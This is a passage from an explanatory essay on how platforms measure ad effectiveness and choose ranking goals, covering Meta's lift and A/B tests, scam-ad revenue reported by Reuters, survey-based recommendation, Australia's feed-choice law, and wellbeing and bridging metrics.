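Burtch and colleagues checked 3,204 lift tests for differences between the test and control groups in age, sex, activity and the 72 numbers that Meta uses to summarise each user for ad ranking. They found that 0.16% of the differences were larger than a common threshold for a meaningful gap, which is about what random assignment should produce. Four of the five researchers work for Meta, and nobody outside the company can repeat the check because the 72 numbers are not public.

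In a lift test, the advertiser misses out on sales to people who would have responded to the ad, and the platform loses an opportunity to sell the winning ad. Gordon and colleagues say that for such reasons advertisers are reluctant to test every campaign, so they still rely heavily on credited sales.

### Why comparisons between ads mislead

Platforms also offer A/B tests, which compare one ad with another but, unlike lift tests, have no group that sees neither ad. The platform randomly decides which ad each person is eligible to see, but its delivery system then selects which of the eligible people see it. Each ad goes to the people most likely to respond to it, which researchers call divergent delivery.

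Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, give the example of a landscaper who wants to know whether to promote her gardens as beautiful or as sustainable. Suppose the platform shows the sustainability ad mainly to nature lovers and the beauty ad mainly to people who like crafts, with these results:

| Ad | Response among nature lovers | Response among craft fans | Share of showings to nature lovers | Overall response |
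|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sustainability | 4% | 1% | 90% | 3.7% |
| Beauty | 5% | 2% | 20% | 2.6% |

The beauty ad does better with both kinds of people, but the sustainability ad gets the better overall result because the platform showed it to a more responsive audience. The landscaper sees only the overall figures, perhaps with a breakdown by age and sex, so she might rebuild her brand around the weaker message.

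Burtch and colleagues found that divergent delivery is common: in 181,890 A/B tests on Meta, 22% of the differences between audiences exceeded the threshold that lift tests almost never crossed. They describe this as intentional and useful, because an advertiser who plans to run an ad through the same system wants to know how the ad and its delivery perform together. That is a good defence for an advertiser choosing between two ads, but it does not help someone who wants to learn which message people prefer. *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests* (Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues, 2025) criticises marketing researchers for misdescribing these tests.

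Giving every version identical settings, including a fixed placement, reduces the problem. Burtch and colleagues found no imbalance in tests set up this way, but only three of the 181,890 tests met all their conditions. A search through two years of tests found just 17 more. Braun and Schwartz argue that platforms have little incentive to offer balanced audiences, because both the platform and the advertiser would lose money during the test. The same selective delivery can produce discrimination in job and housing ads, and Meta has had to adopt a court-ordered remedy for this.

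### What users gain from relevant ads

Platforms say that ad auctions benefit users as well as businesses. Instagram tells its users that the winning ad "maximizes value for both people and businesses". Google's *About the Display Network ad auction* says that advertisers, publishers and users all benefit, because people see the ads most relevant to them.

The formula gives some support to the claim that the goal is benign. Facebook's 2017 guide labelled the bid and the action rate "advertiser value" and the remaining term "consumer experience", and the sock ad won its auction because of that term. A platform also has a commercial reason to consider users' experience, since irrelevant or irritating ads can drive people away. But the formula doesn't show how much users' interests count in practice, because that depends on how large the quality scores are compared with the bids, and outsiders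 can't see either.

Relevance is also an incomplete measure of benefit. A conversion happens when someone pays, usually before they know whether the product is good. A comfortable mattress and a worthless supplement each count as one purchase. The quality score can include some later information, and Facebook's guide listed people's experience after clicking among the score's inputs. But a person who regrets a purchase may never tell the platform.

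Lift tests also do not show whether an ad benefits the buyer, because they usually count website visits, installations and sales. They can show that an ad caused a purchase, which benefits the seller but may not benefit the buyer. A platform could use the same test and control groups to study users' welfare by asking people in both groups, some months later, what they had bought, whether they were glad they had bought it and whether they were in debt.

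Conversion is likely to diverge most from benefit when people are under pressure. Someone who has lost her job may be more likely than most people to respond to ads that promise quick income. A system optimized for responses will learn to show her those ads, even if no advertiser targets unemployed people and the system has no record that she is unemployed.

### Scam advertising

A fraudulent ad can do well in the auction because of its bid and its estimated action rate. A scammer who supplies no goods keeps almost all of a victim's payment, so he can afford a high bid. The estimated action rate is highest for the people most likely to fall for the scam. The only obstacles are the ad's quality score and the platform's enforcement.

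The Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces a series of articles that Reuters published in late 2025 about internal Meta documents. In late 2024 Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. It estimated that it showed users 15 billion ads a day with clear signs of fraud and earned about $7 billion a year from them. People who clicked on scam ads were likely to see more of them, because the system treated the clicks as a sign of interest.

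Meta banned an advertiser only if its software estimated at least a 95% probability of fraud. If those estimates were accurate, nine in ten advertisers with a score of 90% were committing fraud, and Meta kept selling them ads. A high threshold protects honest businesses from wrongful bans, but it also protects Meta's revenue. Meta made suspects below the threshold pay more to win an ad auction. These "penalty bids" make fraud less profitable and reduce the number of scam ads that win, but Meta earns more from each one that does.

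The documents also describe a revenue guardrail. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. According to another document, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads with higher legal risk, so the guardrail equaled about 4% of that amount. Unlike the guardrails on a feed's launch metric, this one limited how much revenue Meta could lose by reducing fraud.

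Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that the documents gave a selective view. He said the 10% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but declined to give a corrected figure. He said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, and that tests of penalty bids had shown fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue. He also said user reports of scam ads had fallen 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content in 2025.

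Stone's objection is a good reason to treat the $16 billion as an upper estimate. The fall in user reports is harder to interpret, because people who get no response may stop reporting. According to a 2023 document, Meta had ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scam messages.

Changes in Meta's enforcement provide stronger evidence. In the second half of 2024, a specialist team cut the share of Meta's Chinese ad revenue that came from scams and other banned content from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said that the team had always been temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. But the figures suggest that the amount of fraud depended heavily on how hard Meta tried to remove it.

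Meta also knew of a broader remedy, which was to verify every advertiser's identity. In its tests in places that require this, scam ads fell by as much as 29%. Staff estimated that verifying advertisers worldwide would cost about $2 billion and up to 4.8% of revenue, and Meta decided to do it only where the law required. After Taiwan required it, Meta's system showed the ads blocked there more often in other countries, which shifted some of the harm to those countries.

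In October 2026 Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over scam ads. *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the complaint draws on the Reuters articles, so the complaint does not independently confirm them. MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026) reports that in another case Meta argued that its terms of service never promised the "impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users. Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads* says a federal judge called Meta's arguments for dismissing a third case "very compelling". Meta may well win some of these cases, but a ruling that it broke no promise would not show that its ads serve users.

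### Automated campaigns

By late 2026 an advertiser on Meta could leave most of a campaign to the company's software. The software could choose the audience within broad limits, set the bids, spread the spending over time and decide whether each ad appeared on Facebook or Instagram. It could also write new versions of the ad and shift money to the ones that worked best. The advertiser still supplied a goal, a budget and a product or service to sell.

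In November 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters bought ads offering a 10% weekly return on investments to test whether Meta would run them. Before the ads ran, Meta's Advantage+ feature offered him ten AI-made alternatives. One included the line "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and advertised a steady income from a "proven system" that did not exist. Meta suggested that he approve them all and let its software find the best performers. He declined and ran his own version, which reached more than 20,000 people. One man who responded had been up all night looking for work.

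Zuckerberg said in May 2025 that Meta would be able to produce and test about 4,000 versions of an ad. Choosing among that many versions resembles the repeated launch tests that shape a feed. If the software keeps the versions that bring in the most conversions, the remaining ads will be persuasive, whether they describe the product well or make false promises. The false promises can arise without anyone intending them, and the advertiser may never read them.

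Automation also makes it harder to say who is responsible for an ad. Rhode Island alleges that Meta's AI tools sometimes helped scammers. *Meta sued over crypto fraud* (Kitson, 2026) reports a class action by three users who say that Meta helped create, place and target fraudulent ads. The Rhode Island complaint cites over 2,000 versions of one ad that offered to reverse Alzheimer's within 45 days. Scammers could have made those versions with other companies' tools, so the number alone does not show that Meta's software wrote them.

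### Who can check the platform's figures

Advertisers can check some of what a platform tells them, because they know their own sales. A chain of shops can stop advertising in half of its cities and compare total sales there with those in the other half. *Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* (2026) points out that such tests count every sale, wherever the seller records it, so they don't depend on any rule for crediting sales to ads. The chain only has to trust the platform to keep the ads out of the chosen cities. But cities differ, and ordinary changes in sales can hide a small effect.

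A lift test on individual people is more precise but requires more trust in the platform, which assigns the groups, withholds the ads and calculates the result. *Close Enough?* (2022), a study of advertising measurement, cites a report that a fault in Facebook's lift measurements went undetected for 12 months. Another weakness of credited sales is that several platforms can claim the same purchase. *Beyond Last-Click* (2025) notes that most attribution research assumes platforms report honestly, and proposes a crediting rule meant to remove their incentive to misreport.

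Users and regulators have much less evidence, because they have no sales records to compare with the platform's account. Their main public source is Meta's Ad Library, a searchable database of the ads on its platforms. Japanese regulators used it to judge how well Meta was dealing with scams. According to the documents Reuters saw, Meta staff identified the search terms people in Japan used to find scams, ran those searches repeatedly and deleted the fraudulent ads that came up. After a few months, the searches found no fraudulent ads for four days in a row.

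Stone said this wasn't misleading, because Meta removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. The removals protected some people, but they were concentrated where regulators were looking, so the searches no longer showed how common scams were elsewhere on the platform. This is an example of Goodhart's law.

Records of harm outside the platform are harder for a company to influence. A British regulator found that Meta's products were involved in 54% of payment scam losses in 2023, a figure that also includes scams without ads. Such records can reveal a problem, but they can't show which auction rule or enforcement decision caused it. Rhode Island has asked a court to appoint a monitor at Meta.

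## What people say they want: surveys, controls and choice of feed

Clicks, return visits and purchases record what people do. Some argue instead for using stated preferences: a platform that wants to know what people value should ask them, either in surveys or by giving them control of the feed. This argument is most persuasive where behaviour is misleading. For example, a single question can reveal that someone who watched a video to the end did not like it.

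A survey collects answers from a few people, and a model uses them to predict how everyone else would answer. A control mainly affects the feed of the person who uses it.

### How a few answers become a score for every video

In his 2021 post, Goodrow explained that YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. It counts the time they spent on the video as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. Few viewers answer, so YouTube trained a model on their answers to predict how everyone else would have responded. It checks the predictions against answers it kept out of the training.

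To build such a model, a platform stores each answer alongside its data about the viewer and the video. The model learns which combinations of viewer and video characteristics go with high ratings, and can estimate the probability that a given viewer would rate a given video highly. The platform needs this estimate before it shows the viewer the video, so the model has to rely on her history and how other people responded. The platform then includes the estimate in the scoring formula as another prediction with its own weight.

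Suppose a platform is choosing between two videos:

| Video | Expected minutes watched | Predicted chance of a good rating | Minutes × chance | Minutes + 5 × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long build-up to nothing | 8 | 30% | 2.4 | 9.5 |
| Guitar lesson | 5 | 80% | 4.0 | 9.0 |

The build-up ranks first on minutes alone. Multiplying the minutes by the chance of a good rating gives a simple estimate of valued watch time, and the guitar lesson ranks first on that estimate. If the platform instead adds the rating prediction to the minutes with a weight of 5, the build-up still ranks first, and the lesson overtakes it only when the weight exceeds 6. A platform using a weight of 5 could truthfully say that its ranking includes user satisfaction, even though dropping the survey would not change the order of these two videos.

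Other platforms also train on survey answers. Tech and Social Cohesion's *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?* describes surveys in which Pinterest asks people what they find helpful, beautiful or inspiring. Pinterest uses the answers to train the models behind its home feed, search and related images.

### A questionnaire on short videos

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey system that researchers at Kuaishou built for short videos. A small panel below the video shows the question "Are you satisfied with this video?", and the viewer can tap "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain" without leaving the video. The panel appears only after the viewer has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point.

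Surveys interrupt people, so the platform shows them on only about 0.5% of views. Viewers respond to fewer than 2% of them, so a million views produce about 5,000 surveys and fewer than 100 answers. In a model trained on all the data together, the answers would have little influence because the behavioural records far outnumber them.

The researchers dealt with this by training a separate part of the model on the survey answers. The main part learns from pairs of videos, where behaviour is used to judge which one a viewer preferred. A smaller branch learns from pairs in which the survey answers differ. Each part can use what the other has learned, but training on survey answers changes only the branch, and training on behaviour changes only the main part.

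A third element of the training passes the survey results to the main part. When people were satisfied with one video and dissatisfied with another, it pushes the main part to score the satisfying one higher. The push is stronger when the main part separates the two less clearly than the survey branch does. Li and colleagues adapted this step from direct preference optimization, a method for training chatbots on human comparisons. The whole system minimises

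*L* = *L*<sub>behaviour</sub> + *λ*<sub>1</sub>*L*<sub>survey</sub> + *λ*<sub>2</sub>*L*<sub>alignment</sub>

where each *L* measures one kind of error and the engineers choose the weights *λ*<sub>1</sub> and *λ*<sub>2</sub>. Only the main part's score ranks the videos, so behaviour remains the foundation and the survey adjusts it.

The researchers ran a seven-day randomised test on 5.1% of traffic in two settings on the platform.

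| Measure | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| Dissatisfied answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| Watch time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Videos viewed | +0.63% | +0.84% |
| Active days in the week (LT7) | +0.042% | +0.043% |

Satisfaction and engagement rose together, which supports the argument that asking people what they want can also benefit the company, but doesn't show which the company would choose if the two conflicted. A better test of its goal would be whether it kept a change that raised satisfaction and lowered watch time. Li and colleagues take the extra time in the app as a sign of "sustained user value", but a week is too short to establish that.

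### Who answers, and what the question asks

People who answer surveys may differ from those who ignore them. Suppose a platform surveys 100,000 viewers, half of whom are satisfied. If 1% of the satisfied viewers and 3% of the dissatisfied ones respond, the platform receives 500 positive answers and 1,500 negative ones, and would conclude that only a quarter of its viewers are satisfied.

A bias that was the same for every video would do little harm to a ranking by predicted satisfaction, because it would lower all the predictions without changing their order. It becomes a problem when it varies between videos, for example if one creator urges his fans to respond. Statisticians can give more weight to answers from the kinds of people who seldom respond, a correction called inverse propensity weighting. This works for differences the platform can observe, such as how often someone uses the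 app, but not if annoyed people respond more often than otherwise similar people. Checking predictions against held-back answers, as YouTube does, has the same limitation, because those answers also come from people who chose to respond.

The wording of a survey question matters as much as the response rate. Li and colleagues asked about satisfaction with the current video because they wanted to measure people's immediate experience, which they distinguish from long-term interests or values. But a viewer can be satisfied with each of forty videos and still regret spending the evening watching them. Training on answers to "Are you satisfied with this video?", "Do you want more like this?" and "Are you glad you spent the last hour here?" would produce three different models. Outsiders therefore learn little from a company's statement that it optimises for satisfaction unless the company also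 publishes the exact question, when it asks it and how many people answer.

Survey-based systems still rely on behaviour. There are so few answers that the model has to fill the gaps from behavioural data, and researchers also use behaviour to check the survey. Li and colleagues found that people engaged more than usual with videos they called satisfying and less than usual with the others, and treated this agreement as evidence that the answers were valid. It does suggest that people were not tapping at random. But the platform runs the survey to find cases where answers and behaviour disagree, and under this check those cases are evidence against the survey.

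Launch tests give platforms another reason to rely on watch time rather than surveys. Suppose 60% of answers are "satisfied" and a change raises this to 60.3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a platform would need about 420,000 answers in each group. At the response rate in the questionnaire study, that would take more than 4 billion views per group. Few platforms can spare that many views, and most can measure watch time far more easily.

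### Inferring value from one trusted signal

Milli and colleagues estimated what Twitter users value without surveying them. They applied a model to three days of data on notifications that recommended tweets. In the model, whether the person valued the tweet is a hidden variable, and arrows show which behaviours depend on it and on each other. For example, an arrow runs from opening a tweet to replying to it, because a person has to open it first.

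The "See less often" button is the anchor, the one behaviour that gives the hidden variable its meaning. If nobody presses it on a tweet they value, as the researchers assumed, all the presses come from tweets that people did not value, which leads to a simple relation:

share of tweets not valued = press rate for those tweets ÷ press rate for tweets not valued

Suppose people press the button on 2% of the tweets that they click on but do not value. If they press it on 0.7% of the tweets they click on, then 0.7 ÷ 2, or 35%, of those tweets had no value to them, and the other 65% did. By the same calculation, if they press it on 0.14% of the tweets they reply to, 93% of those had value. The 2%, 0.7% and 0.14% are invented, but Milli and colleagues estimated probabilities of value close to 65% for clicks and 93% for replies.

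Nobody can directly observe the press rate for unvalued tweets, so the researchers estimated it by comparing notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones that its algorithm had chosen. They assumed that people valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. They call this a rough method that needs care. If the algorithm had learned to attract clicks, people would click more on the tweets it chose, and the measure meant to replace engagement would count those extra clicks as value.

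The arrows in the model also affect the results. People often click on a tweet before deciding they dislike it, so presses are more common after a click. An early version of the model left out this link and treated clicking as a sign of dislike. The table gives the estimated probability that a person valued a tweet, starting from an assumed 0.5.

| Behaviour | Without the link | With the link |
|---|---|---|
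| Clicked on the notification | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Watched the video | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Clicked on a link in the tweet | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| Replied | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Stayed on the tweet for over 12 seconds | 0.25 | 0.95 |

A simpler model, which assumed the behaviours were independent once value was known, produced negative probabilities for most of them. The full model can also use combinations of behaviours that a weighted sum would miss. A long visit to the app was strong evidence of value when the notification had brought the person there (0.91), but weaker evidence when they were already using the app (0.64).

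Milli and colleagues took their standards of validity from educational and psychological testing, which recognises five kinds of evidence. The first is whether the available signals cover the whole concept being measured. The second is whether people act for the reasons the model assumes. This is doubtful for the favourite button, since some people use it to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation. The other three are whether the signals relate to each other as theory predicts, whether the measure agrees with outside evidence such as surveys, and whether using it has good consequences.

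The Twitter study tested only the relations among the signals. Each behaviour that should indicate value did so, and the researchers found the relative strengths reasonable. This test could rule out an absurd measure but not decide between two plausible ones, and the researchers had already revised the model after an earlier version failed it. Comparing the estimates with survey answers would have been a harder test. Still, the method helps anyone trying to verify a goal, because an outsider can dispute an anchor, an arrow or the assumption that people value no random notifications, whereas a weight of 10 on replies comes with no stated reason.

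### Buttons, topics and requests

"See less often" is also a control, because people press it to change what they see. Its effect depends on how the platform responds. The platform might hide one item, lower the score of everything from that creator, or infer that the person dislikes the topic. It might also add one negative example to a history of thousands of positive ones, which would change very little.

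In 2022 the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published a test of YouTube's controls using data from more than 20,000 volunteers, who installed a browser extension that let them reject videos. For some volunteers the extension passed each rejection to YouTube through one of the site's own controls, and for a comparison group it sent nothing. The researchers measured how often YouTube recommended similar videos. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of the unwanted recommendations, removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%.

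YouTube objected that it does not intend its controls to block whole topics or viewpoints. This is a reasonable objection to judging the controls by how similar later recommendations are to the rejected video, because someone who rejects one video about the war in Ukraine may still want news of the war. But it also means that viewers cannot know what "Not interested" does. A platform could state what each button changes and for how long, and outsiders could then test whether that is true.

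Tech and Social Cohesion's essay argues that people use controls when they are easy to understand. It cites a 2021 study in which combining explanations with controls made users feel more competent and more trusting. But feeling in control is weak evidence that the feed has changed, and a button that raised trust without changing the recommendations would help the company more than the user.

Topic settings are more specific than a rejection button. Instagram's Your Algorithm dashboard shows people the interests that Instagram has inferred from their viewing and engagement (Lee, 2025, *Instagram unveils game changing algorithm hack for users and brands*). They can edit the list or add to it (The National, 2026). By June 2026 Instagram was extending the feature from Reels, its short videos, to its main feed and Explore page (International Business Times, 2026, *Instagram Expands User Controls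 Over Algorithm With New Customization Tests*).

A topic list lets people change the subjects in a feed but not the feed's goal. Someone can ask for less celebrity gossip and more cookery, but Instagram still decides which cookery videos to show, and it may choose the ones that keep them watching longest. An outsider could test the setting by taking a set of accounts, removing a topic on a randomly chosen half, and comparing how often the topic appeared in each half.

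Plain-language requests could express more than a list of topics can. On Threads, Meta's text-based app, people can write a post that begins "Dear Algo" and describes what they want to see more or less of, and the feed adjusts for a few days. A language model can interpret a request such as "fewer arguments and more from people I know". But checking whether the feed followed that request is harder than counting cookery videos, because researchers would first have to agree on what counts as an argument.

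### Choosing a different feed

People can also replace the platform's ranking. The social network Bluesky lets outside developers publish feeds with their own rules, such as one that shows every post about owls, and users choose which to follow. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, describes decentralised networks as a live experiment in separating a social network from the ranking of its content, but not yet as a model for regulation. It argues that policy should encourage such alternatives, not just chronological feeds.

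Users can verify the rule behind a chronological feed of followed accounts themselves, because they know whom they follow and can see whether the posts are in order and whether any are missing. Rankings based on surveys or engagement are harder to check. But a chronological feed may not serve people well, because posting time has little to do with what they want to read.

Many apps already have a tab for followed accounts but go back to the recommended feed when reopened. *Better Feeds*, by an expert group convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, calls the choice between today's default feeds and chronological ones a false one, because many better designs exist. That is a good argument for doing more than letting people switch to a chronological feed, but platforms can offer that switch and improve the ranked feed as well.

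### Australia's choice of default feed

Australia has gone furthest towards regulating the default feed by law. On 8 September 2026 the government released a draft of its Digital Duty of Care, which requires online services to find and reduce foreseeable risks of serious harm. *My feed, My Way* (2026), a media release from the Prime Minister of Australia, describes a plan for platforms to notify new and existing users and offer them a choice of default feed. People over 16 could keep personalised recommendations or see the friends and creators they had chosen to follow.

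Parliament passed the law on 25 November. *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government won the Senate votes it needed by agreeing to let Australians sue platforms that breach the duty. The maximum fine is A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The broader duty takes effect after a 12-month transition.

The feed choice still depends on further rules. A September commentary from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) explains that the draft allowed the government to specify "user-empowerment tools" by legislative instrument, and that the government had already announced the feed choice as one of them. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) reports that the vote lets the minister decide which services must offer the choice and how the controls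 must work. The government was still consulting on these rules in late November.

How much the choice changes will depend on details the September plan leaves open. The plan specifies whose posts appear in the alternative feed but, as GeekRadar points out, not their order. A platform could show only posts from followed accounts and still rank them by predicted engagement, so users who chose that feed would not have opted out of the engagement goal. The plan also does not settle which feed the many people who ignore notifications would get.

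Some campaigners wanted a stricter rule. Macquarie University's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law* describes a model, supported by the campaign group Teach Us Consent and the Greens, in which platforms would need explicit consent before using an algorithmic feed, and people who did nothing would get the simpler feed. Caitlin McGrane, a researcher at RMIT University in Melbourne, compared the government's pop-up to website cookie notices, which people find annoying and which she thinks do not work. EducationHQ's *Digital Duty of Care a welcome step* quotes her as saying they give an "illusion of control".

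Angus, Burgess and Third (2026), in *Australia Wants an Off Switch for 'The Algorithm.' That's the Wrong Fix*, argue that the debate has the wrong target. They welcome the duty of care, but say that algorithms are not harmful in themselves and that publicity about an off switch overshadowed the wider reforms. The government's argument is narrower than that publicity suggested. Hutchinson (2026), in *Australia’s proposed algorithmic opt-out gets pushback*, quotes the communications minister, Anika Wells, who said platforms had optimised their feeds "for engagement and for attachment, not for well-being". She objects to the goal, but an opt-out lets individuals avoid it without requiring platforms to change it for everyone else.

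### Mosseri's claim about chronological feeds

Two days after the draft appeared, Adam Mosseri told Australian journalists that people who switch off Instagram's ranking have a worse experience. He claimed that engagement can fall by as much as 50% and that satisfaction scores drop sharply (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*). He attributed this to posts from companies, brands and publishers, which he said overwhelm a chronological feed, so people miss more of what they care about.

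A large fall in engagement is plausible, because Twitter's users saw about 38% fewer posts a day on a chronological feed. Constantin replies that such a fall is no argument against the law, because Australian legislators see high engagement and long hours on the app as the harm. She also argues that Instagram created the glut of brand posts, since its ranked feed rewarded professional accounts for posting often.

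Her first reply addresses engagement but not satisfaction. If people say they like the chronological feed less, a defender of stated preference has to take that seriously. The reply about brands is more useful because it suggests a remedy. Instagram could limit how many posts each account contributes, or put friends before companies, and still show only accounts a person follows. The September plan appears to allow this, so Mosseri's objection may apply to a cruder feed than the law would require.

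The satisfaction claim can be tested, but Mosseri's remarks leave out most of the information needed to test it. It matters whether Instagram assigned people to the chronological feed at random or observed those who chose it. Suppose 50% of the people who switch were satisfied before and 50% are satisfied afterwards, compared with 65% of everyone else. Comparing the two groups would show a 15-percentage-point gap even though switching had no effect.

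Outsiders would also need the survey question. If Instagram asks about individual posts, a feed full of brands will score badly. People might still prefer that feed overall because they finish with it sooner and do something else. The length of the test matters too, because someone moved to a chronological feed may need a few weeks to unfollow the accounts that clutter it. The response rate in each group would show whether the same kinds of people were answering.

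Meta could do all of this without revealing its code or weights. It could publish the question, the assignment method, the dates, the response rates and the average answers for each group. The test would not have to be large. If satisfaction fell from 60% to 50%, about 400 answers in each group would usually be enough to detect the drop. If only 2% of people responded, Instagram would need to send the survey to about 20,000 people in each group.

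Australia's notifications could provide an independent test. If the regulator required platforms to send them to randomly chosen users some weeks before the rest, researchers could compare the two groups before everyone had the choice. They could ask their own question about satisfaction and see how many of the people who switched went back later.

The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) lists data access schemes and "sock puppet identities" (artificial accounts) among the bill's research provisions. Researchers could use artificial accounts to count the brand posts in a chronological feed, but they would have to ask real users whether they are satisfied with it.

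## Wellbeing and social outcomes as goals

Asking users whether they liked a video doesn't measure its effects on other people, or changes in the users themselves that are too slow for them to notice. A user may truthfully say she enjoys posts attacking the opposing political party, while politicians learn that attacks reach her best. Advocates of outcome goals argue that a company whose rankings reach billions of people should be held responsible for such effects, even if every user is satisfied.

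In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) argue that attention can bring money and power, so a platform that directs attention also influences which kinds of behaviour are rewarded. They treat the divisiveness that results from these incentives as an externality, a harm to people who had no part in the decision, and want platforms to offset it by rewarding posts that build understanding across divides. *A framework for designing AI systems that support community wellbeing* quotes Zuckerberg as accepting a similar responsibility in 2018, when he said Facebook's services should be "good for people's wellbeing" as well as fun.

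The case depends on how much ranking affects these outcomes. Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge that researchers dispute whether digital media caused the rise in affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and the other. If ranking has little effect on a country's divisions, holding platforms responsible for those divisions will achieve little. The case is stronger for more direct effects of ranking, such as changes in what publishers and parties post.

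### Five outcomes and their measures

"Wellbeing and social outcomes" covers several things that change at different speeds and need different measures.

| Outcome | Usual measure | Typical period of change |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary mood | Short surveys repeated during use, such as "How angry do you feel?" from 0 to 100 | Minutes or hours |
| Life satisfaction | A rating of one's life as a whole, often from 0 to 10 | Months or years |
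| Mental health | Symptom questionnaires, such as the PHQ-9, which scores nine symptoms of depression over the past two weeks | Weeks or months |
| Informedness | Quizzes on current events, or on which headlines are true | Days or months |
| Relations between groups | Feeling thermometers, and questions about trust, cooperation and support for violence | Months or years |

On a feeling thermometer, people rate each of the two largest parties from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives her own party 80 and the other 25 has a gap of 55. If she later gives her own party 70, the gap falls to 45, even though she likes the other party no better than before.

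An intervention can succeed on one measure and fail on another. Ovadya and Thorburn cite a study in which an intervention reduced partisan animosity but increased support for partisan violence, so a platform that used only a feeling thermometer would have counted it as a success. A feed can also affect mood without a lasting effect on emotion. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports an experiment in which a changed feed affected people's anger while they were using it, but not measurably after the experiment.

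Governments have long combined several measures for this reason. Partnership on AI cites the OECD's Better Life Index, which includes both crime rates and surveys of whether people feel safe walking alone at night. It also describes an engineering standard, IEEE 7010, that recommends measuring users' wellbeing before and after a product change and comparing the difference with that among non-users. The comparison removes the effect of events that affect both groups equally, such as a recession or a hard winter. But users and non-users may differ in other ways, a problem that a randomised test avoids.

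### Scoring posts for an outcome

None of these measures can score an individual post. Suppose a woman sees 200 posts a day and rates her life once every three months. Each rating follows about 18,000 posts, and her job, health and family probably affect it more than any one post does. Some effects also depend on how many people see a post. Ovadya and Thorburn point out that a post might improve relations when one person sees it but not when 10 million do. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) calls long-term wellbeing a major open problem, because designers have to define it, measure it in a working product and optimise for it over months or years.

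Designers therefore need a proxy that a model can calculate for each post. *What are you optimizing for?* (2021) describes how a company usually turns an outcome into a concept, finds a metric for the concept and adjusts the ranking by that metric. Each step can lose part of what the company cared about.

One proxy is the content of the post. A classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, can score a post for qualities that designers associate with good or bad outcomes. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) describes how Jigsaw, a unit of Google, added scores for curiosity, nuance and personal stories to Perspective API, a tool that rates comments for websites. A platform can apply such scores without knowing anything about the reader. But the scores measure only whether a comment looks constructive, and a polite comment can still mislead people.

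Bridging uses people's reactions instead, and favours content that people approve of even though they usually disagree. The platform first has to identify the groups, for example from past likes. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) writes *a*(*s*, *G*) for the share of group *G* that agrees with statement *s*. One simple bridging score multiplies these shares:

bridging score = *a*(*s*, *A*) × *a*(*s*, *B*)

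| Post | Liked by group A | Liked by group B | Overall approval if A is 80% of users | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal for a compromise | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 |
| Attack on group B | 95% | 10% | 78% | 0.095 |
| Puppy video | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.81 |

A feed ranked by each reader's predicted likes would show group A the attack above the compromise. Ranking by overall approval would put the attack first for everyone if group A made up more than about 59% of users. The bridging score puts the compromise first regardless of the groups' sizes, because enthusiasm from one group cannot make up for rejection by the other.

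The puppy video scores higher than both political posts, a problem Ovadya and Thorburn raise. Promoting puppies would increase cross-party approval without improving political debate. A platform could apply the score only to political posts, or combine it with a content classifier. Bridging also differs from showing people more posts from the other side, which some research suggests can make relations between the two sides worse.

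The best-known bridging system in use is Community Notes on X, formerly called Birdwatch, through which users add context to misleading posts. It selects which notes to display and does not rank the main feed. *Birdwatch* (2022) describes an algorithm that places raters along a continuous range of viewpoints, so it does not have to sort them into groups. In simplified form, the model is:

predicted rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

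The system learns all these quantities from the ratings and displays a note only if its helpfulness is high. If we treat the attack post as a note, leave out the first two terms, and give group A a viewpoint of +1 and group B −1, then a helpfulness of 0.525 and a slant of 0.425 reproduce the groups' approval rates of 95% and 10%. The compromise has a helpfulness of 0.60 and no slant. If four-fifths of the raters belong to group A, the attack's average rating rises to 0.78, but its helpfulness stays at 0.525.

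### Ranking by users' stated values

A platform could also let each user decide which values the feed should promote. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues built such a system for X and described it in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), a paper for the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, including caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. Schwartz arranged them in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other.

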